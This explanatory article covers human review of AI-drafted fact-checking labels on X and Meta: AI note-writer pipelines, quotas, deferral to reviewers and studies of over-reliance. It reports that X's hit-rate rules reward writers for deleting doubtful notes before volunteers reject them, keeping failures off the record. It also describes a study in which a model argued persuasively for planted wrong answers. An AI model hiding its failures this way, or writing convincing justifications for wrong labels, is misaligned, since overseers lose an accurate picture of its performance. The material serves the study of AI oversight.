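# Human review of AI fact-checking labels by experts and crowds

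## What a fact-checking label is and who reviews it

A fact-checking label is a public judgement about a claim, shown next to the claim. It may be one word, such as "false", or a short text with a link to a source. X (formerly Twitter) calls these short texts Community Notes. According to its developer documentation, a note can have up to 280 characters and must include a source link. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has a feature of the same name, and its *Community Notes* page says notes can have up to 500 characters.

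Until recently, people wrote almost all labels. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now draft many of them, but a person or group still decides whether each draft appears. Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop. How much human review adds depends on who does it and when. This is also hard to measure, because deciding what counts as a good label itself requires someone's judgement.

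### The steps of a fact-check

Researchers usually divide fact-checking into four steps: choosing a claim, finding evidence, reaching a verdict and explaining it. *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this division, adapted largely from *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021).

A claim from British television illustrates each step. In late 2021, Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight members of two fact-checking teams for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). One team was at the independent organisation Full Fact and the other at a large UK news organisation. One fact-checker had just written about a programme on which two people said that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated.

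A fact-checker first has to decide whether a claim can be checked. Das and colleagues give the example of someone calling reggae the most soulful genre of music, which is a preference. A claim about what a stranger ate yesterday is factual, but probably nobody else can verify it. The hospital figure is factual, and evidence is available to check it. The checker then has to decide whether the claim is worth a day's work. One news editor told Procter and colleagues that this depends on spread, severity and amplification (the risk that a fact-check gives a fringe claim a bigger audience). The hospital figure had gone out on national television and people had repeated it many times, but its potential for harm was fairly low because the speakers were urging viewers to get vaccinated.

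Finding evidence was easy in this case because the fact-checker had recently covered the subject and knew that the real figure was about 36%. It is often the slowest part of fact-checking, and the two teams did it differently. Full Fact generally collected documents and statistics, and called an expert when the topic was unfamiliar. The news organisation almost always wanted an expert to quote, to protect its reputation for impartiality.

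The fact-checker then had to choose a verdict, which was the harder part of this easy case. The number was plainly wrong, but it supported a correct point, that vaccination greatly reduces the chance of going into hospital. The fact-checker called the number "substantially misleading". "False" would also have been defensible, but a viewer who saw only that word might have concluded that the vaccines did not work.

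So the explanation has to convey some of what a verdict would. A note on this claim might read: "About 36% of COVID patients in hospital are unvaccinated, not 90%. Vaccination does greatly lower the risk of ending up there." The note and a link to the statistics fit within X's limit.

Das and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that fully automated systems could not yet handle false claims that went beyond simple declarative statements. Much of the research covered only part of the fact-checking process. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, cites a content analysis in which only 31% of the papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

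AI writers, the automated accounts that draft and submit notes on X, now carry out all four steps. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest AI writer, which their team at SpaceXAI built. One model estimates which posts are likely to get a published note, language models research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. People still influence which posts are chosen, because X builds the list of candidate posts from users' requests for notes and from questions they ask its chatbot, Grok, such as "is this true?"

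The hard part of the hospital claim is also hard for a model. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) prints the instructions for another AI writer, which tell the model to focus on a post's main claims, ignore trivial errors and leave satire and opinion alone. To follow them, the model would have to decide whether the 90% figure is the main claim or a detail in a sound argument for vaccination. Two sensible people could give different answers, as could two runs of a model. Models also make more obvious mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note that dated an incident to September 2025 and said this was after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, though he was serving a second term at the time.

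### Three kinds of reviewer

Professional fact-checkers are journalists or researchers who check claims for a living, working under an editor and following a published method. There are few of them. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab in June 2026, across 116 countries and 70 languages, down from a high of 464 in 2024. More than 100 fact-checkers answered a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's umbrella body, and three-quarters of them reported being financially vulnerable or in crisis.

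Crowd workers are laypeople paid per task to judge claims or labels, mostly in research studies. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), workers rated each item from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading), with up to 54 ratings per item. When they looked for evidence or read some before rating, they reached a consensus at one end of the scale on many more items.

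Volunteer contributors are platform users who write and rate notes without pay. When Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, examined X's programme in 2025, almost 1.3 million people had enrolled and more than 280,000 had written at least one note. Only 30,000 to 40,000 wrote a note in a typical month of 2024, and the top 1% of note writers produced almost a third of that year's helpful notes. Meta asks its volunteers to be over 18 and to have an account that is more than six months old and in good standing. AI writers on X can also write notes, but only people can rate them.

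### When the review happens

Newsrooms review a fact-check before publishing it. Someone reads the draft, questions a source or changes a sentence, and an editor decides whether it runs. Procter and colleagues point out that the team again has to worry about amplifying a false claim at this stage, because it must report the claim without making it appealing.

On X, ratings from volunteers decide whether a note is published. A bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement among people who usually disagree, uses the ratings to give each note one of three statuses. X shows Helpful notes to everyone and hides those marked Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that most notes never leave Needs More Ratings, some because too few people rated them and others because their support came mainly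 from one political side. A good note that nobody rates therefore stays hidden, just as a bad one does. An editor's backlog can also leave a label without a decision, but on X this is the usual outcome.

A European network of fact-checkers has proposed combining the two arrangements by having professionals verify the crowd's notes, so that urgent ones could skip the vote (Mündges, 2026, *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*).

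Correction after publication is weaker on the platforms than in a newsroom because nobody can reword a published note. A Meta contributor can delete a note but cannot edit it, and X says that its own teams cannot edit notes either. If a Meta note has a wrong date, it can only stay up as it is or come down, whereas a newspaper could correct the date. On both X and Meta, the person who wrote a post can ask for another review of a note on it. Meta then passes the note to different contributors and leaves it visible during the review. New ratings can make a note disappear and reappear during its first two weeks, after which Meta locks its status.

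### How researchers score labels

The obvious measure is accuracy, or how often labels match the known verdicts on a set of claims. Those verdicts usually come from professionals. *Ev2R* (2024), for instance, uses a collection of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged and on which 21 automated systems had competed.

The other common measure is agreement, or how often two judges give the same claim the same verdict. A raw percentage can flatter them. R Street Institute found that human note writers on X marked 82.4% of the posts they wrote about as misleading. Two writers who handed out verdicts at random, at that rate, would agree on about 71% of posts (0.824² + 0.176²). Statisticians correct for this with a score called kappa:

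kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two writers actually agreed on 80% of posts, their kappa would be (0.80 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.31. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is interpreted in much the same way and can be used with larger groups of judges and missing ratings.

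People often disagree when they use these scales. The experts in *NewsBench* (2026), who checked claims from AI news reporting, reached an alpha of only 0.39 on the test set. One claim they checked was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts can reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires. Annotators of political claims in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020) agreed more, with a kappa of 0.637, compared with 0.684 in an earlier study of simpler claims.

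Reviewers can agree on a verdict but rely on different evidence. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), two annotators gave identical verdicts throughout a test batch, but when both found a claim supported, they had relied on the same document only 29% of the time. This hardly matters for a one-word label, but a note has to cite a source, so two reviewers who agree on the verdict may still want different notes.

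Evidence on whether professional fact-checkers agree with one another is mixed. *FACTors* (2025) describes a comparison in which fact-checking organisations agreed on the verdict in 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks, but *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) cites earlier work in which professional organisations agreed very closely. The 2023 paper itself studied volunteers on Twitter, whose majority verdict matched that of users who replied to posts with links to professional fact-checks on 80.2% of the posts that both groups covered. This raw percentage includes some matches that occurred by chance.

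All this limits what an accuracy figure can mean. In *NewsBench*, senior experts settled the reference verdicts because their colleagues disagreed so often. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was identifiably ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Scoring the AI against the experts' verdict would have counted its answer as an error. The review shows that some apparent AI errors come from problems with the reference verdicts, but it covered only disagreements in one direction, so it cannot show that the AI was the better judge overall.

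The study of crowd workers sensibly gets around the problem by comparing the crowd's ratings with journalists' ratings, and the journalists' ratings with one another. If the crowd agrees with a journalist as closely as a second journalist does, the journalists' ratings can't be used to measure much improvement beyond that.

### From partner newsrooms to AI writers

Meta's programme in the United States relied on professional fact-checkers at partner organisations. Meta surfaced suspicious posts, and the fact-checkers chose which claims to check, did their own reporting and rated the posts. Meta then reduced the distribution of posts the fact-checkers had found misleading or false, according to PolitiFact, one of the partners. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme, and PPC Land reports that its last day was 7 April 2025. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, which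 carry no penalty for the post.

Whether readers gained or lost labels depends on what one counts. Mündges compares the 900 notes that appeared in the first six months with some 35 million Facebook posts that Meta labelled in the European Union over a similar period, though notes and labelled posts are different units. On 9 September 2026, Meta said that notes had reached twice the daily volume of the old fact-checks. It also announced that it had begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked, and found a note on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta's claim and Indicator's finding can both be true if volunteers are labelling different claims from the ones professionals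 would pick. On 10 September, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. The board pointed out that notes often rely on fact-checking themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*.

The volunteer model began as Birdwatch, which Twitter launched on 25 January 2021. At first the notes appeared on a separate website open only to users in the United States (Rappler, *Twitter's Birdwatch forum lets users add context to misleading posts*). Fact-checkers were wary. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, an adviser to the International Fact-Checking Network, wrote on Twitter that agreeing on what counts as misinformation "isn't easy", even within one community (Poynter, 2021). In November 2022 the company renamed the programme Community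 Notes and began placing highly rated notes directly under posts.

On 1 July 2025, X announced that outside developers could build AI note writers, under the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (The Week, 2025). It accepted the first one on 2 September. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have since helped to raise the number of Helpful notes per day by 86%. According to Indicator, by May 2026 eight AI writers were producing about half of all notes visible to X's users.

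## How a model drafts a label and what is filtered out before people see it

The SpaceXAI team built an AI writer for X called the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, according to Miller and colleagues, who paused updates for four weeks that month to measure a stable system. More than 24,000 posts a day reach it through its largest feed, and software discards nearly all of them before volunteers have a note to rate.

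Ratings are scarce, so the designers try to predict how volunteers will rate a note before anyone rates it. A note generally needs at least 10 ratings to become Helpful and at least 5 to become Not Helpful. Of the notes stuck at Needs More Ratings, 54% have fewer than 10. Every weak note takes up attention that volunteers could have given to a better one.

### Choosing the posts

X sorts candidate posts into four feeds, according to how strongly users have signalled that a post is misleading. The Small feed (about 428 posts a day) and the Large feed (2,308) require several explicit requests for a note, while the XL feed (6,489) requires one. For the XXL feed (24,389), an indirect signal is enough, such as a question to Grok. X also considers how useful a requester's earlier requests were.

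Suppose someone posts the television clip about unvaccinated hospital patients. A single question to Grok could put the post in the XXL feed within minutes, and it would reach the smaller feeds only as requests came in. The median post in the XXL feed is about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the Small feed, but far more of the XXL feed's posts need no note.

Volunteers can write notes about any post on X, and about 27% of the posts on which they earned a Helpful note in June never entered even the XXL feed.

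The Community Writer then applies the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that estimates whether a post will get a Helpful note. Its inputs include likes, replies and views, the author's follower count and history with Community Notes, and the post's age, language and text. Miller and colleagues trained it on earlier posts from the feeds, using whether each had received a Helpful note from any writer as the outcome to predict.

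Training the model this way is different from training it to find false posts. A false post that few people see will probably never collect 10 ratings, so the model learns to drop it, which the designers intend as a way to save ratings. The training data also put an accurate post in the same class as a false one whose notes split raters along political lines, since neither got a Helpful note. The model can therefore give a false post a low score because raters disagree about its notes.

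Posts that pass go into queues. The software takes the smallest feeds and the highest scores first, and starts with the newest post in each queue.

### Writing and rejecting drafts

Two language models research each post. One, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. The other, Grok 4.20, is a general model with longer instructions. Both can search the web and X, open links and examine images and video. CN Grok also receives the sources that users suggested most often when requesting a note.

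Either model can output no note if the post is not misleading or good sources are lacking. Otherwise, the system generates up to three drafts from each model and keeps the best one from each, using ClaimOpinion, a small model that X offers to every AI writer. ClaimOpinion predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion.

The drafts then go to further models, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector is another Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. It can do its own research, and it predicts whether the draft would become Helpful on that post. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 100 of the Community Writer's latest Helpful notes and 100 recent failures, and rejects the draft only if it repeats a specific earlier mistake.

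Posts with pictures or video get another check, the Screenshot Rejector, which receives images of the post and of every page the note cites. If the note says a photo comes from an earlier event, the cited page must show exactly the same photo. A draft that fails gets three more attempts and must pass all three.

The score a draft needs to pass depends on demand for a note. The Helpfulness Rejector is stricter on the larger feeds, and on the two largest it is stricter still if the Notable Post Model was less confident about the post. A note giving the correct hospital figure could fail when the clip had drawn only one question to Grok, then pass a few hours later, once several users had requested a note. If the software first handled a post within 45 minutes of publication, it waits another 45 minutes, scores the post again and may attempt a new draft. In June these second attempts led to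 Helpful notes on 58 posts.

### What happened to 682,889 posts

The table follows the XXL feed through the Community Writer from 2 to 29 June 2026, using the counts that Miller and colleagues published.

| Stage | Posts left | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| In the XXL feed | 682,889 | 100% |
| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| With a draft note | 76,787 | 11.2% |
| With a submitted note | 8,981 | 1.3% |
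| With a Helpful note | 946 | 0.14% |

The Notable Post Model removed 566,240 posts, by far the most of any step. The writing models produced no draft for almost 40,000 of the rest. The rejectors and other checks then blocked every draft for 67,806 posts, or 88% of the posts that had at least one. For each post that had a note for volunteers to judge, the software had dropped about 75 others.

Volunteers could vote on notes for 8,981 of these posts, and the Community Writer needs people's approval to publish a note. Software screened out the other 673,908 without a label, and the design has no step at which a person checks those decisions.

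Most of those posts surely needed no note, since one person asking Grok a question is weak evidence that anything is wrong. But some did need one. According to the published figures, the XXL feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which human writers earned a Helpful note, and that share fell to 55.8% after the first filter, the Notable Post Model, ran. The model therefore dropped roughly 24% of the posts in the feed that had earned such a note, compared with 83% of the feed as a whole. That seems reasonable for a filter meant to save ratings, but the estimate leaves out misleading posts that no volunteer wrote about.

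A dropped post can be considered again. More users may request a note and move the post into a smaller feed, another AI writer may select it, or a volunteer may write about it. In June, 30% of the posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal. But each route depends on another user or writer noticing the post.

The refusals also leave little public record. X's developer guide lists "not misleading" among the classifications a note can carry, but R Street Institute found that AI writers had marked every post they wrote about as misleading. When a model finds nothing wrong with a post, it normally submits no note.

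An AI writer's refusals can be made public. Alex Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* publishes the recent refusals of an AI writer that covers only American politics, with counts of the reasons. The two most common reasons are that the post is off the subject and that the fact-check the bot found addresses a related claim rather than the one in the post. The Community Writer is too large for anyone to read every refusal, but people could check a random sample.

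### Deleting notes after three ratings

The Community Writer can delete a note it has submitted while volunteers are still rating it. Every 60 seconds, it collects the latest ratings of its notes and runs them through a deletion model. This model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that uses the rating counts to estimate the probability that a note will become Helpful. The counts are split by whether the rating is favourable and by whether the rater is at one end of the range of viewpoints, the other end or the middle. If the note looks unlikely to become Helpful, the software deletes it.

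A note can be deleted once three volunteers have rated it, based on the software's prediction of how the rest of the vote would go. With three or four ratings, the model's confidence must be high, and from five onwards a lower threshold applies. X's own algorithm generally needs five ratings to call a note Not Helpful, so a note can be deleted before the official process could have rejected it. Miller and colleagues found that the predictions improve as ratings accumulate, so the earliest ones rest on the least evidence.

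Early deletion saves volunteers time. It is one reason the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings in June, far below its share of proposed notes.

### Entry tests and quotas

The Community Writer uses the same interface as any other AI writer and must follow the same rules. To enrol, a developer needs an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and is not already a Community Notes contributor. A new writer starts in a test mode, in which its notes are not public. X also lets developers have a draft scored before they submit it.

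To leave the test mode, a writer has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes:

- At least 95% must have links that load.
- A classifier must clear at least 98% of harassment and abuse.
- At least 30% must have ClaimOpinion scores above those of the bottom fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. A link can load even if the page is irrelevant, for example. The checks also reject few serious applicants. Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts, of which 13 never submitted the 50 notes. Of the other 52, only 5 failed, all on ClaimOpinion. Another 15 passed but never published anything, and the remaining 32 showed notes to volunteers.

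After that, the volunteers' ratings determine how many notes a writer may submit. X calculates a hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / all counted notes

A writer with 20 Helpful notes, 5 Not Helpful and 75 undecided has a hit rate of (20 − 5) / 100, or 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. A hit rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers as a group would have a hit rate of about 1.4%, enough for roughly five notes a day.

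X calculates the rate over both the past 14 days and the last 100 notes, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for covering posts that few people see. To guard against sudden changes, X also limits new writers to 10 notes a day until they have submitted 20 in total, and established writers to five times their recent daily average. If volunteers reject at least eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, that writer's quota falls to two a day.

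A writer's results also determine which posts it can see. Every writer starts with the Small feed. The larger feeds require at least 100 written notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and a Not Helpful rate of at most 10%. For the XXL feed, a writer's Helpful notes must also outnumber its Not Helpful notes by at least 100 over 90 days. The same margin gives access to live ratings, which the deletion model needs to run.

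These rules largely explain why the Community Writer discards so many drafts. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the quota by ten, so a writer can publish more by holding back doubtful drafts. This puts writers that specialise in contested subjects at a disadvantage, because raters are more likely to disagree about their notes. Mahadevan expects the political bot to get a low helpfulness rating.

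Under this formula, a writer also benefits from deleting bad notes early. A deleted note still counts in the total, but it does not subtract from the Helpful notes as a Not Helpful one would. If the writer in the example had deleted its five bad notes before volunteers rejected them, its hit rate would have been 20 / 100, or 20%, and its quota 500 instead of 200. It would also have had no rejected notes on its record. Anyone comparing writers by their Not Helpful rates therefore has to count deletions too, as Miller and colleagues do.

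### A simpler pipeline

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe a much smaller writer that they ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The writer separates three jobs.

In the first step, Grok-4-fast looks for evidence. It reads the author's profile and the replies, partly to see whether other users are treating the post as a joke. It then searches the web and X for sources, with instructions to include outlets from the left, centre and right, and returns a list of links with a short description of each. In the second step, another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the list and chooses one of three answers: write a note, no note needed, or not enough evidence. It drafts a note from the listed links only if it chooses the first answer. The software then checks the draft's link, length and ClaimOpinion score.

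Because the steps are separate, a researcher can tell whether a bad note came from a search that missed the right source, a second step that misjudged the post, or a draft that claimed more than the evidence supported. This is harder to tell when one model searches, decides and writes in a single run, as the Community Writer's models do.

The pipeline, which was instructed not to write a note when unsure, classified 29.0% of the posts it retrieved as needing no note and another 6.9% as having too little evidence. Li and Bakker then looked at what happened to these skipped posts, a kind of check that the Community Writer's funnel lacks. Of the posts classified as needing no note, 39% later received one from a human writer, and 7.8% received one that became Helpful. For the posts classified as having too little evidence, the figures were 45% and 12.2%.

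By the volunteers' standard, about one in thirteen posts in the first group and one in eight in the second deserved a note. The real shares may be higher, because most human notes stay undecided. Among posts the pipeline had skipped for lack of evidence, human writers added notes to 94% of those about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content, but only 33% of those about politics and elections. People evidently found something to cite in many of these cases. Li and Bakker suggest adding tools such as reverse image search, which their pipeline did not have, for suspected AI images.

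### Where drafting fails

Finding the right evidence seems to be harder for models than reasoning from it. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) reports that fact-checking systems reach 54.2% to 72.8% accuracy when they search for their own evidence, and more than 81.6% when researchers give them human-selected evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that supplying good evidence for each claim more than tripled the models' average F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. *CIVI* (2026), which tested ten models on questions about government information, traced 72.1% of their failures to retrieval.

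AI writers cannot read some of the evidence because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, as do social platforms. If a county election office explains a delayed count on Facebook, a volunteer can read the explanation and link to it, but an AI writer may have to wait until a reporter repeats it on a page the software can open.

Models sometimes invent links. Mahadevan had this problem with an early version of the political bot. The current version cites only links returned by a search, and the software discards any draft in which the model has typed a web address itself. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young describes a stricter check in which a model reads the linked page to see whether it supports the note. X's entry test only requires the page to load.

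Breaking events are difficult because the evidence may not exist yet, and a search that finds nothing can look like proof that nothing happened. Young's model tended to state that something had not happened after only a little research. One example in its instructions concerns rumours that Donald Trump had died. Instead of calling the rumours false, the preferred note says only that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August 2025, according to Reuters, which would stay true whatever the next day's news was.

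A wrong draft can do damage even if volunteers never approve it. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. As Columbia Journalism Review reported in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note never became public, but contributors could see it and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared. The bot eventually corrected itself. The Screenshot Rejector demands an exact match and is meant to catch this sort of error before the rating stage.

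Other drafts are accurate but miss the point of the post. R Street Institute found that when volunteers rated an AI note as not helpful, they gave "note not needed" as a reason 50.6% of the time. One rejected note correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that joked about it. Another was correct that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

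Li and Bakker's AI writer still treated some satire and personal opinion as claims to correct, even though replies were checked for signs of a joke. Young added a sarcasm filter after the bot had produced too many poor notes. The filter ran after the draft was finished, but Young thought it should run at the start, before the bot began fact-checking a joke.

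## Which labels a person checks and what the person is shown

On X, volunteers can rate every note that an AI writer submits, but an organisation with more draft labels than its reviewers can check has to choose which ones they see. It can publish the labels its model is confident about and send the rest to a reviewer, which computer scientists call deferral. How well this works depends on whether the model's confidence predicts its mistakes, and on whether reviewers still think for themselves after seeing the model's answer.

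### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a model has labelled a claim "false". Let p be the chance that the label is right, and q the chance that a reviewer would get the claim wrong. L is the cost of publishing a wrong label, and c is the cost of a review. Publishing at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. A review costs c, and since reviewers make mistakes too, it leaves an expected cost of qL. The label should therefore go to a person when

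(1 − p)L > c + qL

Suppose a review costs £5, a wrong label costs £100 and reviewers get 20% of such claims wrong. Having a person check a label then costs £25 on average, £5 for the review and £20 for the reviewer's mistakes, so a person should check any label that has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If a wrong label costs £1,000, the cut-off drops to 20.5%. It never drops below 20%, even at higher stakes, because below that point the reviewer would be wrong more often than the model. When the stakes are very high, finding a more accurate reviewer may therefore matter more than adding another review.

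These quantities are hard to estimate. L depends on the kind of mistake, since a "false" label on a true post hurts its author and a missed falsehood hurts readers. The right q is the error rate on the claims that reach reviewers, which are probably harder than average. And p has to come from the model's stated confidence, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that labels with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

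### A thousand labels

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 labels. It assigns 800 of them with high confidence, and 97% of those are right, which leaves 24 errors. It assigns the other 200 with low confidence, and only 65% of those are right, which leaves 70 errors. Without review, 94 labels are wrong.

Suppose people review the 200 doubtful labels. If they judge each claim for themselves and are right 80% of the time, they leave 40 errors. If they let the model's labels influence them, they might correct 40% of its 70 errors, which is 28, and wrongly change 10% of its 130 correct labels, which is 13. That leaves 42 + 13 = 55 errors.

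| | Errors in 800 confident labels | Errors in 200 doubtful labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 24 | 70 | 94 |
| Independent reviewers | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| Reviewers who lean on the model | 24 | 55 | 79 |

At £5 a review, either group costs £1,000. If each error costs £100, the independent reviewers save £3,000 and those who rely on the model save £1,500. Both groups are worth paying, but relying on the model halves the savings.

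The 24 confident errors remain in every row because nobody checks them. After independent review they make up more than a third of the remaining errors, and better reviewers would not catch them. This is the reason for random audits, in which a person also checks a sample of the confident labels. An audit of 100 confident labels would find about three errors, so it would correct very little directly. But if the model's real accuracy on these labels had fallen to 90%, the same audit would find about ten, and the organisation would know that it was trusting the model too much.

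### Sorting by confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this kind of deferral at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences that the company's chatbot, Gemini, wrote in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters checked each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference answer.

The automatic checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The model's confidence was the share of these remaining runs that agreed with the majority. If 20 of 33 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", its confidence was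 about 61%.

For comparison, 475 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific rated the same sentences without AI help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The model was right 87.7% of the time, so having these people decide every label would have made the results less accurate.

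On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the people's majority was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the people's verdict on those sentences and the model's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The improvement is small because people decided only about 15% of the sentences, with a net gain of about 30 correct labels.

By the same figures, the model was 87.7% accurate and made about 236 errors. Deferral missed about 125 of them because they were on sentences above the confidence cut-off, which no reviewer would have seen. The model was wrong on roughly 8% of the sentences above the cut-off, so the case for audits is stronger here than in the example with 1,000 labels.

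The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the model alone, so the gain is less likely to be due to chance. A bigger concern is that Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and people may not outperform a stronger model on the cases where its confidence is low.

### Showing the evidence or the verdict

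Jain and colleagues next asked whether the checker could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate than they were on those sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 participants each. One group worked without the checker, and the others saw different parts of its output, such as its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence score.

The table gives individual participants' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of these groups. The bottom right figure follows from the others in its row.

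| What participants saw | All sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy significantly. They raised accuracy where the model was right, but the small rise where it was wrong could easily be due to chance. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the model was right, but made them considerably less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance, meaning that people accept a machine's wrong answer when they could have found the error. The reviewers who relied on the model in the example above, keeping 90% of its correct labels and fixing 40% of its errors, are quite realistic.

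The evidence an AI model finds can help a reviewer even when the model's verdict is wrong. A model might find the page with the correct hospital figure, 36%, and still misjudge the claim of 90%. A reviewer can get the answer right from the page alone, but if the verdict is shown too, the reviewer has to overrule it.

Whether a verdict is worth showing depends on how often it is right. If the accuracy rates in the table held for any set of sentences, a single reviewer would do better with the verdict than with evidence alone when the model was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the model alone would do better than a reviewer who had seen its verdict. On these rough figures, showing one reviewer the verdict is the most accurate choice only in this narrow range.

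Other remedies for over-reliance did little. Participants who saw the model's confidence score along with everything else still accepted its wrong verdicts. So did participants offered a bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of answers right. Participants shown the checker's arguments for both verdicts side by side did not follow its errors, but they gained nothing when it was right, possibly because they ignored such a long text. Showing search results without the selected quotations made no difference, which suggests that the useful part of the checker's work is picking out the relevant passage.

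To measure the effect on the whole system, the team collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. These reviewers' majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining it with the model's confident verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unaided reviewers. Some of that rise may have come from practice, because the team let people from the earlier experiments take part again. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were in the model's confident verdicts, which no reviewer would have seen.

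### Explanations that replace the source

People over-relied on automatic fact-checkers well before chatbots. Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018), in *Believe it or not*, showed participants a system that rated the reputation of news sources, judged whether each headline supported a claim and then predicted whether the claim was true. Participants became more accurate when the prediction was correct and often less accurate when it was wrong. When they could change the ratings with sliders and see the prediction update, they often recovered from the system's mistakes, though the sliders were less useful when the system was right.

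Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested what happens when reviewers get a language model's fluent explanation instead of the source. Their 162 participants checked answers that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. The researchers planted errors so that about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third read a language model's explanation.

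| Group | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it and the 30% error rate. People who read explanations accepted around three in five of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly between the groups, because these people also accepted nearly all of the right answers, and most answers were right. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy and the time saved might well choose explanations. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the reviewers who read explanations would have scored even better overall while still missing most of the errors.

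In this test, the researchers told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. They told participants, however, that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A system that actually checked for errors would probably mislead people less. Still, a model that has drafted a bad label may well produce an argument for it, and a good argument of this kind is hard to distinguish from a real check. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

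All three groups were also about equally accurate when the answer was a simple fact, such as a location, but people with the full article did significantly better than people with an explanation when it was a list or summary. A note that condenses several sources into a few sentences is more like a summary, so approving one without opening its links is riskier.

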